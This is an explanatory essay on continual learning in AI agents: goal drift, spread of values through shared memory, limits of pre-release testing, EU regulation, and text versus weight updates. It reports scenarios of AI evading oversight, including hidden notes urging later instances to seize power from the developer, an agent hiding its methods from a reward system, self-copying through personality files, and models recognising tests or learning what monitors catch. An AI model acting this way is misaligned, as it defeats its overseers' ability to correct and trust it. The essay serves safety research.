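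Ngo also gives reasons to doubt that AI systems will systematise their values as much as people do. Even people systematise mainly in morality, and rarely feel a need to unify their tastes in food. He expects early AGI systems to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more room for complicated values than brains do and can learn from more data. Developers may also favour stable values, since a product whose values shift is unreliable. Further training can also narrow values. For example, an agent that values resources in general but then works only with money might end up valuing only money.

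All of this relies on an analogy with people. When Ngo wrote, he knew of no clear case in which an AI system had reorganised even its beliefs in this explicit way.

### Would reflection really change the goals?

An agent might question its methods well but never question its purpose. Accountants regularly ask whether a procedure still works without asking whether they should serve their clients. Developers could encourage this by penalising a model whenever it starts to reconsider its highest-level goals. Herd doubts that this would last, because the agent would have to reason well about every complex system except itself. But he allows that it might work for long enough to matter, and a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could help.

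A related dispute is whether a capable agent needs fixed goals at all. In the written dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one participant holds that a capable system must be able to work towards goals, but that its goals may differ with the context. Such an agent would aim for correct invoices in the billing project and a good itinerary when it booked a trip, with no overall goal behind both. The other participant claims that such goals are unstable when the agent reflects on them. If the first participant is right, the agent has no single top goal for reflection to revise, and a conclusion it reaches in one project may not carry over to others.

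Good values learned in training may also survive reflection. A kind agent that examines its values has a reason to keep them, because it would judge any replacement by the values it already has. Herd compares this to a kind ten-year-old, who is unlikely to become a sadist by twenty. But he thinks the comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because people have brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working as they learn, and language models lack them. It is unclear how well training can do the same job. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious hope that better training of a model's character could keep reflection from overriding its values.

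An agent with one clear goal would have even less reason to change it, because it has no conflict between goals to settle, as one respondent to Aether's survey noted. However, the general-purpose assistants people use have many aims, and even a single goal can contain a word like "person" whose meaning the agent might reconsider.

Survey respondents made the same distinction between thinking about goals and changing them. Eight of nine expected continual learners built on language models to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected reflection to cause significant goal drift in early transformative systems, meaning AI that could do most full-time jobs or the jobs that earn over half the world's wages. These are a handful of researchers' opinions about future systems, so they can't settle the dispute.

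### When one agent's values reach others

A change in one instance's goals matters much more if other instances acquire it. Researchers call this memetic spread, after "meme", an idea that passes from mind to mind. An instance could pass on a value by writing a note in a shared memory bank, or through training if the instances share weight updates.

An indirect version of values spreading between AI instances has already happened through people. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports that Adele Lopez documented chatbot characters known as spiral personas, which encourage users to start them in new chats and to post text online that helps others do the same. The essay's example of a more direct channel is a CLAUDE.md file shared by several copies of Claude Code working together. That channel exists, but this doesn't show that values have spread through it.

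Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that some values would spread better than others. An instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to make future instances share its aim, unlike one that cares only about finishing today's invoices. Values that lead an AI to seek influence would therefore tend to become more common, and Mallen thinks many of these are dangerous. In his example, an AI sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it leaves a note in a memory that people can't read, urging later instances to care more. Over time the concern grows until it motivates the AI to take power from the developer.

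A toy calculation shows how a small advantage could compound. Suppose one instance in 1,000 has such a value, and each round of memory updates multiplies the odds of an instance having it by 1.1. After 73 rounds, more than half of all instances would have it. But if reviewers also cut the odds by a tenth each round, the net multiplier would be 0.99, and the value would slowly die out. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that imperfect review could stop such a value from spreading if its advantage is small and reviewers can recognise the notes.

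In the comments on Mallen's post, a critic argued that selection among text memories is milder than reinforcement learning's selection on weights. The critic reasoned that if training didn't produce an agent that seeks power, searching for better notes for the same fixed model probably wouldn't either. The critic expected careless work and cheating to spread first, because notes that bring quick results would be selected over notes whose benefits take longer to appear.

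The reply was that deployment gives an agent more reason to think ahead. Almost nothing it does in a training exercise matters afterwards, whereas its work on a real project continues, and future versions of the agent can advance or undo that work. An agent asked to improve oversight of AI might therefore hide its methods from a flawed reward system so that training doesn't replace it with a worse researcher. The critic accepted that long-term thinking is more natural in deployment, but still considered harmful text memories unlikely while the weights stay fixed. Mallen calls the risk speculative and writes in his post that nobody has seen a clear example.

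Text would be the riskier medium if an agent tried to copy itself. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites a scenario by the writer Egg Syntax in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and starts new agents that load them. The files would be small, and the agent could load them into an already available model. The banking experiment showed that one model can benefit from another's notes, although knowing which credit card to recommend is much simpler than having a personality. The essay still treats hidden spread through shared, unreadable memory as the greater concern.

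### What agents have done in long runs

Herd wrote in September 2025 that he had found no experiment that directly tested what happens when a model reasons about its goals. The closest was a 2024 study in which Lucassen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4-generation models returned sensibly from a failing subgoal to the goal above it. There were also anecdotes of GPT-4o claiming in long conversations to be conscious and to want to survive. It is hard to tell from a conversation whether the model has acquired a goal or is playing a character that the user encouraged.

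More controlled experiments test whether agents keep following an assigned goal. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, found some goal drift in every agent they tested, in runs of more than 100,000 tokens. The agents seemed more likely to copy patterns from their earlier actions as their contexts grew. One danger that motivated the study was intrinsification, in which an agent comes to treat a temporary means, such as making money, as a permanent goal.

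Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each agent ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages and news pressed it to reduce emissions instead. The researchers measured drift at each step as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total,

where B_goal is the money in stocks that fit the instructions, B_other is the money in stocks that don't, and B_total is the whole budget. An agent with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. Over 30 steps, all the newer models stayed at roughly zero, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

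The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with its record in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Some other models seemed to recognise the correct goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Across the trading experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift. A company that upgrades the model behind an agent but keeps the old agent's records might therefore pass on the old agent's mistakes.

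Much of this drift looks more like habit than a new goal. In one version, the agent had to reduce emissions temporarily, then return to maximising profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. But an agent that had adopted reducing emissions as its goal would presumably have put the new money into environmental stocks too.

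More reasoning sometimes helped agents follow new instructions. When the researchers changed the instructions from profit to emissions after 15 steps, the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version that reasons before acting switched. The model only had to notice what its instructions were, not ask whether they deserved to be followed, so this result doesn't refute the argument from reflection. The models are several generations old by October 2026, the main experiments used ten runs per condition, and the results in a second setting, a hospital emergency room, depended heavily on the environment. No agent could save a conclusion about its goals and act on it in a later session.

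A low drift score also depends on when the measuring starts. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated societies of characters with values taken from the World Values Survey, an international opinion study. It measured drift as the difference between a character's values in its first two conversations and in its whole history. With GPT-4o, only 1.9% of characters drifted on the strict measure. Yet across the models, the population's values ended up giving more weight to survival and security than the original profiles did. The models were playing characters, so the study doesn't show that any model's own goals changed. But a developer who used an agent's first week of real work as the baseline could likewise miss changes that happened during that week.

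## Do tests and laws made for fixed models still work?

A pre-release test measures how one saved version of a system behaves in a sample of situations. Suppose testers give the billing agent 3,000 tasks, drawn at random from the work they expect it to do, and it never hides a fault. If it hid faults in a fraction p of such tasks, the chance of seeing none in the test would be (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls below 5% once p passes about 0.1%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%.

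A test's conclusion holds only if real work resembles the sample of tasks tested and the agent stays the same. Testers of frozen models already have to worry about whether the sample is representative, and with continual learning they also have to account for changes in the agent.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), describe the difference with a state z, which covers everything a system carries forward, including its memories and weights. The system's output depends on z and the current input, and its failure rate in state z is F(z). The test gives an upper bound on F(z₀), the failure rate at release. A customer six months later is relying on F(z_t), which the test doesn't bound unless somebody knows how far z can have moved from z₀.

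Even a strict limit on drift can greatly weaken a test's guarantee. If the average KL divergence between the tested and updated systems is at most ε on the same mix of tasks, the failure rate can rise by at most √(ε/2). With ε = 0.05, that is about 16 percentage points, so a guaranteed failure rate of at most 0.1% becomes one of at most about 16%. To keep the guaranteed rate below 1%, ε could be no more than about 0.00016, which might leave the agent little room to learn. The real rate could be far lower than these limits, but the original test wouldn't show it.

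### What the test leaves out

The gap depends on what the system changes when it learns.

| What changes | What the pre-release test still describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The context of a long session | Sessions about as long as those in the test | Behaviour after weeks of accumulated context |
| Notes and skills | The agent with its original memory | The agent with notes from a customer's work |
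| Stored activations | The model with none of them loaded | Any effect of the stored numbers, which testers can't read directly |
| Scaffold and tools | The model in its original scaffold | New tools, permissions and ways of combining steps |
| Weights | The saved snapshot | The updated model on any input, including work unrelated to the update |

In the first four rows, a developer can restore the tested system by clearing what has accumulated. But customers will rarely use the cleared version, because they want the agent to remember their work.

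The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then learns from users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. It also learns to give way when users object to a refusal, because most of those who object turn out to have a good reason. The test report no longer describes CodeBot's abilities or its refusals, even though nobody has attacked it.

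The initiative is concerned with weight updates, but an overly broad note about a user who doesn't want refusals could have a similar effect.

### Why testers can't easily simulate months of memory

Testers could fill an agent's memory with invented notes before testing it. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's post on memetic spread that this may not be enough, even if the invented memory is as large as a real one. Real notes come from a long chain of events, and the agent keeps some notes and discards others along the way.

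In the billing project, a note from March might affect how the agent handles a complaint in April. The customer's reaction leads to another note, and a clean-up in May deletes the first note but keeps the second. By September, hundreds of such choices have shaped the memory. Testers who invent a plausible set of September notes may miss a kind of note that those choices tend to preserve.

The order of events can also matter, and even ten lessons can come in more than 3.6 million orders. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that testers vary the order of a user's disclosures, the pauses between sessions, changes of topic and the memory settings. It also warns that if a simulated user seems to grow dependent on a system, that doesn't show that a person would.

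Some failures take a long time to appear. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a note or an edited skill can have no effect until a later task uses it. *OpenART* (2026) measured a shorter delay by changing an agent's surroundings during adversarial tests. Over 10,000 runs, the median gap between the agent reading the changed material and its first unsafe output was 37 actions. A test that stopped 20 actions after the agent read the material would have caught only a quarter of these failures. These were deliberate attacks within single runs, so they don't show how long a bad note would take to cause a failure in ordinary use.

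A developer could instead test real copies of the agent at regular intervals. If a million customers each had their own memory, repeating the 3,000 tasks for every customer would take three billion test runs a week if done weekly. Testing a sample of customers would take far fewer runs but could miss rare problems. Mallen adds that the people who do this testing may already be busy with the next model.

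*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers the easier option of testing the agent without simulating its later memory and hoping that the results carry over. It is cautiously optimistic about this for systems whose updates are text and sufficiently bounded. *The Memory Trap* gives a reason to doubt this approach, because the agents in that paper became much less safe with notes from a few ordinary sessions.

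Mallen's critic argues that selection among text memories is milder than training. If that is right, a good test result before release still provides some evidence. But in a comment on Redwood Research's post, the critic accepts that this evidence is weaker if the developer worked hard to prevent scheming (a model secretly working against its overseers) in training but did nothing about it during deployment.

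### Testing how a system changes

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that testers study a system's trajectory, the path it takes as it learns. They divide continual learning into three levels, according to whether the lessons are kept in the context window, in a store outside the model, or in the agent's own weights or structure. A product can combine all three. An agent that rewrites its own structure belongs to the third level even if its weights are frozen, so the levels don't exactly match the division between text and weights.

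It would be very hard to compare a folder of notes with billions of weights directly. The researchers therefore describe each system by its capabilities, meaning what it can do, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Their method has four steps:

1. Testers run many copies of the system through long simulated histories. They write some of the inputs in advance and have simulated users supply others in response to what the system does. In some runs, the system chooses its own next task.
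2. After each round of feedback, the copies learn in the same ways as the released product.
3. At regular intervals, testers switch learning off and measure each copy's capabilities and propensities.
4. The testers use these records to train a predictive monitor, a program that takes a system's current state and upcoming inputs and forecasts how it will behave later.

The simulated histories might show that copies of the billing agent start hiding faults after a long run of praise for fast releases. The company could then watch for that pattern in real use and step in early. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the simulations to be most useful for estimating how often ordinary use leads to trouble, and the forecasts for spotting an attacker who is steering the system.

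The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a system might learn from repeated tests how to pass them. Switching learning off during the measurements helps with this, but a system could still recognise the whole simulation as a test and behave better there, as Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge.

Testers also have to decide what to measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model more likely to mention goblins, a change that testers would be unlikely to think of checking for in advance.

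The paper proposes a method but reports no trial of it. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole method, but other researchers have tried something like its parts. Al-Tawaha and colleagues came close to the third step when they gave agents longer and longer histories and repeated the same test messages with storage turned off, but their histories were fixed in advance, so an agent's replies couldn't affect what happened next.

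For forecasting, Pacchiardi and colleagues point to work by Bigelow and colleagues (2025), who used a statistical model to predict a language model's behaviour as evidence built up in its context. This predicts behaviour within one context, not over months of stored lessons. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares an agent's next action and its behaviour in the rest of the task with and without a particular memory. This can help find a memory that is already causing harm, but it doesn't forecast what the agent will learn next.

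### When forecasts may fail

Forecasts work best when similar systems with similar experiences end up behaving alike. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that learning systems may instead be chaotic, like the weather, so that small differences grow exponentially. If two copies start a distance d₀ apart, their distance after t sessions is roughly

d_t = d₀ e^(λt),

where λ is positive in a chaotic system. Suppose two copies differ by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference doubles every ten sessions. After 100 sessions, it spans almost the whole scale. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about 33 sessions.

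Nobody has shown that deployed agents behave this way over long periods. Dabas and colleagues found that biasing only a small fraction of an agent's memories could shift its choices almost as much as the largest shift they observed. This shows that a small difference in memory can have a large effect, but it doesn't show that the effect keeps growing.

A system may also settle into one of several stable patterns, called attractors. Suppose one billing agent starts with customers who like to be consulted, and another with customers who want quick decisions. The first saves notes about asking first, retrieves them often and gets praised for following them, so it saves more. The second does the same with notes about acting alone. After a few months, it may take a lot of contrary feedback to change either agent.

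If testers simulate only the first kind of customer, every copy will look safe. Even with a realistic mix, they can miss a rare pattern. Suppose one customer in 1,000 leads the agent into a harmful pattern. The chance that 200 simulated histories all miss it is 0.999^200, or about 82%. Among 100,000 real customers, about 100 would end up with the harmful version. An attacker could also search for the unusual inputs that produce it.

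A single pair of diverging histories can show that a system is sensitive to small differences, and a single new stable pattern shows that testers had not found them all. To rule out either problem, testers would have to know every state the system could reach. Pacchiardi and colleagues respond that how common these problems are is an empirical question, and that evaluators should start measuring them in today's agents.

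They also want developers to choose ways of learning that are easier to forecast. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings two systems closer together whenever they have the same experience e:

‖U(z, e) − U(z′, e)‖ ≤ c ‖z − z′‖, with c below 1.

With c = 0.9, a difference between two systems shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size after 50 shared updates. This shrinkage would prevent chaos but also make old lessons fade. An agent that learned about the invoice format in January would end up almost the same as one that never had, unless later experience repeated the lesson. A developer might therefore want contractive updates for some parts of an agent's behaviour but not for its memory of facts.

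### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing material about it from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that this will protect less once agents can learn on the job. A fixed model can look up the missing material, but it can absorb only a limited amount in one context window. An agent that learns continually could study the same sources for months and keep what it worked out.

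The essay cites O'Brien and colleagues (2025) as evidence that filtering is currently the strongest defence against people who deliberately train a model to be harmful, but says this defence is unlikely to carry over to continual learners. Filtering already protects open-weight models less well, because anyone who has the weights can train the model on the material that was filtered out. Filtering out information about how a company monitors its agents has the same problem if the agents can find that information during deployment.

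The essay responds that filtering can still shape a model's tendencies early in training. For example, a model trained on little text about AI systems deceiving people might be less inclined to deceive when first deployed, even if it later comes across such material. If so, filtering could also affect which lessons the model looks for. The essay does not measure how long this effect would last.

Another advantage of storing lessons as text is that a filter can check what the agent kept as well as what it read. Monitoring can also become less effective if an agent learns from the monitor's decisions, because each rejection gives the agent information about what the monitor catches.

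### Laws that treat a model as a finished product

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which lawmakers use as a rough measure of ability. In the Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) cites provisions of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 as examples. He argues that this measure will become less reliable if models gain abilities from use. For example, a model below the threshold at release might later learn enough in a university laboratory to need the oversight it was exempt from.

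Required audits have a similar weakness if they happen only before sale. Some reformers would regulate a company's practices instead of each model, but Wilf-Townsend points out that this also works less well if important changes happen after the model leaves the company.

Deciding who is liable for harm may also become harder. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination by its model. A second company adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent then uses it in a way that unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally. The agent caused the change but may not have understood the risk. The developer knows more about such risks but didn't control how the agent used the model. The second company chose to adapt a general model to an industry with its own risks.

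Wilf-Townsend doesn't say who should pay, and the answer may depend on who controls the learning. A developer that runs the model on its own servers and decides what the model can learn from still has a lot of control after release. The developer has much less if the model learns on a customer's computer. A court would also find it easier to trace harm to a dated note than to a weight update.

Regulators could respond by monitoring each customer's version of a model. Wilf-Townsend warns that this might threaten privacy, since what a system has learned from someone can reveal a lot about them. Regulators could instead restrict how developers let models change.

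### What the EU AI Act requires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative claims that current rules, including the EU AI Act, assume a clear line between development and deployment. This is only partly true of the Act, which has specific provisions for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. High-risk systems include some that identify people from biometric data, such as facial images.

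The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out developers' duty to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs, and to deal with any loops that remain. For example, a face-recognition gate might wrongly reject some people more often than others, then learn only from the faces it accepted. It would then get fewer examples of the people it already recognised badly.

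Article 43 of the EU AI Act covers the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. But according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

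This could work well for narrow changes. The provider of the face-recognition gate might plan to let the system adjust its matching threshold for local lighting, within a range the provider had already tested. A general-purpose agent is much harder to cover because its provider can describe how it learns but not what thousands of customers will teach it. To describe in advance how that learning will affect performance, the provider would need something like the forecasts Pacchiardi and colleagues propose.

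Article 43 also lets providers in most of the Act's listed high-risk areas carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside body. In those cases, the company that wants to avoid a new assessment also writes the plan that determines whether it needs one. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models themselves.

These duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act partly because technical standards and national preparations were late. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The details of the exception may also have changed, because the Omnibus amended Article 43 and the Commission's page still shows the earlier wording.

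The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, and one of its recitals gives continued learning as a reason. Vokinger and colleagues, cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, similarly argued for monitoring medical devices after approval and repeating standard tests while the devices learn. That is more practical for a device with one medical task than for an assistant that handles invoices, travel and legal questions.

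Monitoring also has to produce evidence that a regulator can check. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of research on testing agents, found that few of the regulation-focused papers contributed a way to monitor systems in use. It is also an open question how to connect monitoring records to a company's legal claims. A company could therefore have months of detailed logs and still have no accepted way to show that its system had changed only as planned.

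## Which approaches are developers likely to adopt?

Testers and regulators will find their work easier if agents keep learning from notes than if their weights change every week. People who disagree about which will happen are often forecasting different things. They may be predicting which approach developers will release first, which will be good enough for most jobs, or which an AI system would need for the hardest research, such as founding a new branch of mathematics.

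Developers have already adopted text memory, in which a model saves notes and reads them later, ahead of the other approaches. It is harder to predict whether notes will be enough for nearly every office job, and whether any number of them would let a model invent a new science. Someone could expect the first and still doubt the second.

### The case for text

The simplest argument for text is that agents already use it. In February 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that skills and context would handle continual learning well enough, and that this would be clear within the year. He pointed out that developers replace their models every few months. A company that trained lessons into one model's weights would have to train them into the next model too, or keep using the old one.

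The pace of releases therefore matters a lot. Suppose custom weights are worth b dollars a month more to a company than notes, that retraining and retesting them on a new model costs K dollars, and that a better model arrives every m months. Custom weights pay off only if

b × m > K.

As a hypothetical example, if K is $30,000 and a new model arrives every three months, custom weights must provide more than $10,000 a month in extra value to be worthwhile. If a new model arrived only every two years, the threshold would be $1,250 a month. Slower releases would therefore favour custom weights.

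A new model can use its predecessor's notes without retraining. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) estimates how long a context window might last if a model keeps its notes there. In the essay's example, a model with a million-token window reserves half of it for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day, writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes on each, and stores longer documentation on disk, the other half fills up in 50 days. The essay suggests that by then a new model may be available that can compress the notes it inherits.

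According to the essay, models write poor notes because they can't yet judge what a later session will need, and it sketches a way to train them. One session would do a task and write notes, and new sessions would then use those notes on other tasks. The reward would depend on how well all the sessions did, minus a penalty for long notes. About a tenth of the later tasks would be unrelated to the first, so the model would also learn when to ignore its notes, a skill the agents in *The Memory Trap* badly needed. The essay doesn't report any test of this training method.

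Dean Ball concluded that on-the-job learning needs no new architecture after a coding agent impressed him by reusing a lesson from two months before. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, went further in a quote in Transformer, saying that developers need only keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning.

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond argued in February 2026 that the key-value cache already makes a frozen model behave as if its weights had changed. He thought developers might gain little from going beyond this as long as better models kept arriving. Leaving the weights alone also keeps users' private data out of them. But Hammond expected a mixture of methods, with developers also looking for ways to turn a session's cache into a small weight change, which they could compare with the old model before using it.

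Business customers may also want consistency. Gabe Goodhart told IBM that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users, which raises security concerns. Notes have the same effect, but a customer can clear them.

### The case for weights

New employees often need six months before they are worth their pay. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel doubts that an agent could simply keep six months of experience in its context window. His reasons are that the cache can't keep growing as the model learns from more users, and that compressing experience helps a learner find general patterns. Cursor collects billions of tokens in each round of training its Composer model, thousands of times more than a million-token window can hold.

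Patel also thinks developers are wasting their most valuable data. He estimates that around 30–50% of a developer's computing power goes to serving users, and that work does almost nothing to improve the model. Some lessons can only be learned in deployment. A developer can run a thousand copies of an agent on the same software bug, but nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times to see which decision mattered, so an agent would have to learn such work from a few real cases. That is a good argument for learning during deployment, but the lessons from one election could go into notes, so the case for storing them in weights rests on Patel's point about compression.

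*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (Knoche, 2026) argues, mainly from Google's work on Titans and HOPE, that weight methods may be closer than people assume. In one experiment, Google's researchers took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, replaced some of its frozen parts with blocks that update at different speeds, and trained it further. The model then learned two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it forgot the first language when it learned the second. With three levels of updating blocks, it did almost as well as if it had studied only one language.

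This is a harder test than recalling a fact, but the models were still small. Knoche notes that Google's Jeff Dean has said future Gemini models could use Titans.

Cost is another problem. Developers save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, and they lose that saving if every user has different weights. Small adapters reduce the loss, but HOPE can change almost all of its weights. Knoche therefore expects developers to begin with updates computed offline and shared among many users, or to begin by serving companies rich enough to pay for their own version. A company that pays a senior engineer $200,000 a year might pay a lot for a model trained on its code and internal discussions.

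A commenter on the essay suspects that the main shortage is training data. Developers mostly use books and documents to train models to handle long inputs, and these rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. A model might need many such examples to learn how to learn.

### Could notes teach a model a new science?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more radical claim in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He imagines training a language model on data that contains no trace of linear algebra, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asking it hard questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

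To understand eigenvectors, the model first has to understand matrices, and then what it means to multiply by a matrix. It must do this in a fixed number of layers, each of which can build only on the layers below. The model could write explanatory notes, but it would have to make sense of them from scratch each time it produced another word. A student's brain, by contrast, changes as she reads, so after a few weeks, sentences that meant nothing to her become clear. If she could send her notes back to her earlier self, she would still need weeks to understand them.

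A commenter replied that the text a model writes carries results from its top layer back to the bottom. A well-chosen explanation might let the early layers quickly form a useful representation of an idea, which the cache would then hold. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that work well for it. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model's notes are just more of the same kind of material.

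The dispute is about whether any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass through its layers. Nobody had run the experiment when they discussed it, but Byrnes pointed to signs that language models struggle with ideas missing from their training data. For example, he said in March 2026 that mathematicians had not seen them invent useful new concepts, though claims about what models can't do go out of date quickly.

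The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test, but doubted that automating AI research requires passing it. Machine learning already has well-developed concepts, and many improvements need no new concepts. If so, agents with text memory could speed up AI research and perhaps help find better learning methods, even if Byrnes is right about new sciences.

Byrnes's argument is a reason to doubt that text will be enough for the hardest research, but it doesn't imply that developers will soon make Claude or ChatGPT update its weights. He expects advanced AI to come from a different kind of system that learns much as the brain does. Another commenter mentioned Doc-to-LoRA, a February 2026 method from Sakana AI in which one network reads a document and immediately produces an adapter for another, but Byrnes didn't count this as real continual learning.

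### Eight methods on the same tests

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) offers the most direct evidence on this dispute. It compares eight methods, giving each the same computing budget within a test. Two methods rewrote text, four trained all the weights, and two compressed the context into a cache or a temporary weight change.

The researchers tested four kinds of change. The first was the sequence of unrelated tasks in which the instruction-writing method GEPA forgot most of what it had learned about finance. In the second, models had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without forgetting facts that hadn't. In the third, they read annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise over the next 30 days. In the fourth, agents carried out chains of actions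 in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email.

| What changed | Rewritten text | Trained weights | Compressed context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of task | Quick gains, mostly lost at the next stage | One method ended with all three scores at or above the start | Little lasting gain |
| Facts | Best score on new facts (0.24), but unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | One method gained on new facts without a matching loss, while another's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 | Almost no effect |
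| Financial conditions | Failed to predict later years | The best method reached about 62% on later years | The better method stayed at about 55–58% |
| The agent's surroundings, after three actions | Success rose from 32.4% to 46.5% | Success rose from zero to 40.0% | Not tested |

The researchers conclude that text alone is not enough in most of these settings. That seems fair for the two methods they tested, but both use a single set of instructions or a single playbook for every task. Cheng and colleagues' program-repair agent did much better with a separate skill for each kind of work than with a single shared one.

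Text methods also did better in some respects than the conclusion suggests. GEPA learned the new Wikipedia facts better than any weight method, and it damaged the old facts less than one of the weight methods did. The Gmail results can't show which approach is better, because the text method used a model with 32 billion weights, while the weight method used one with 8 billion and trained it on a stronger agent's successful sessions.

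No method of updating the model's weights did best on every test either. The method that best preserved old skills, by pulling each new version of the model towards the previous one, also halved the model's score on unchanged facts. Reinforcement learning with a simple correctness reward handled changed facts well but got worse at predicting share prices, where the reward is mostly noise. A developer who chose to update weights would therefore still have to match the training method to the kind of change, or combine several methods. The researchers warn against treating the results as a final ranking.

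### What people predicted

Aether asked AI safety researchers for forecasts in a survey it describes as low-effort. Only ten people replied, and one asked Aether not to publish their answers. Aether recruited the respondents informally and made every question optional. The respondents included PhD students and staff at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk.

Five of the seven people who answered put the chance that continual learners will be widespread within three years below 50%, and three of them put it below 30%. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI systems would be continual learners. These answers are compatible if transformative AI is more than three years away. The majorities mean little, because the highest and lowest answers to each forecasting question were 70 percentage points apart.

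The survey question covered effective continual learners in general, so its results don't show whether respondents expected them to learn through written notes or weight updates. One respondent gave such systems a 40% chance, but would have given about 65% for working prototypes that weren't widely used because of cost, reliability or security. Another expected effective continual learners to take 10 to 15 years.

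Some public predictions are old enough to check. In December 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that continual learning would probably get "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. By the end of the year, his prediction looked partly right at best. Coding agents could carry useful lessons from one project to another, which met Ball's standard. But text memory still failed in basic ways, and as of early October no major developer appeared to have released a general-purpose model that routinely updated its weights from use. None of the products described so far had shown the six months of growing understanding that Patel wants from an AI video editor. Mowshowitz's forecast did better because text became the usual method, though whether it is "good enough" depends on the job.

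In two results from November 2026, models changed weights directly, without ordinary training. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fixed a known fault in a small language model by editing its weights. The edit raised the small model's score on a maths test sixfold. The edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who wasn't involved, thought Astra could do this only because it had trained on accounts of people doing the same.

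In the other case, a model with 27 billion weights edited itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of eight reported sessions, and three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. The researchers want a person to approve every self-edited model. Neither experiment is a product that learns from its users.

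Predictions for later years differ widely. In June 2025, Patel gave 2032 as his median date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, because he expected automated programmers to speed up the research. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expected that fixing the weaknesses of agents, including their lack of continual learning, would take about a decade. The three weren't forecasting exactly the same thing.

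### What could keep developers on text, or move them off it

Companies keep adding notes, skill files and instructions for their agents to read. Programmers review these files alongside their code, and tools from several developers can load them. A company that switched to updating the model's weights would have to decide which sessions to train on, test the result and store old versions, and its staff could no longer correct a lesson by editing a sentence. An early choice to store lessons as text can therefore make it easier to stay with text, even if weight updates would have been better for a company starting from scratch.

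But the same files could make a later switch easier. Two years of notes and session logs are a ready-made training set, and a method like Doc-to-LoRA could turn some of those notes into an adapter. The company could keep the notes as the official record and use the adapter for speed, though people might stop reading the notes once the agent no longer needed them.

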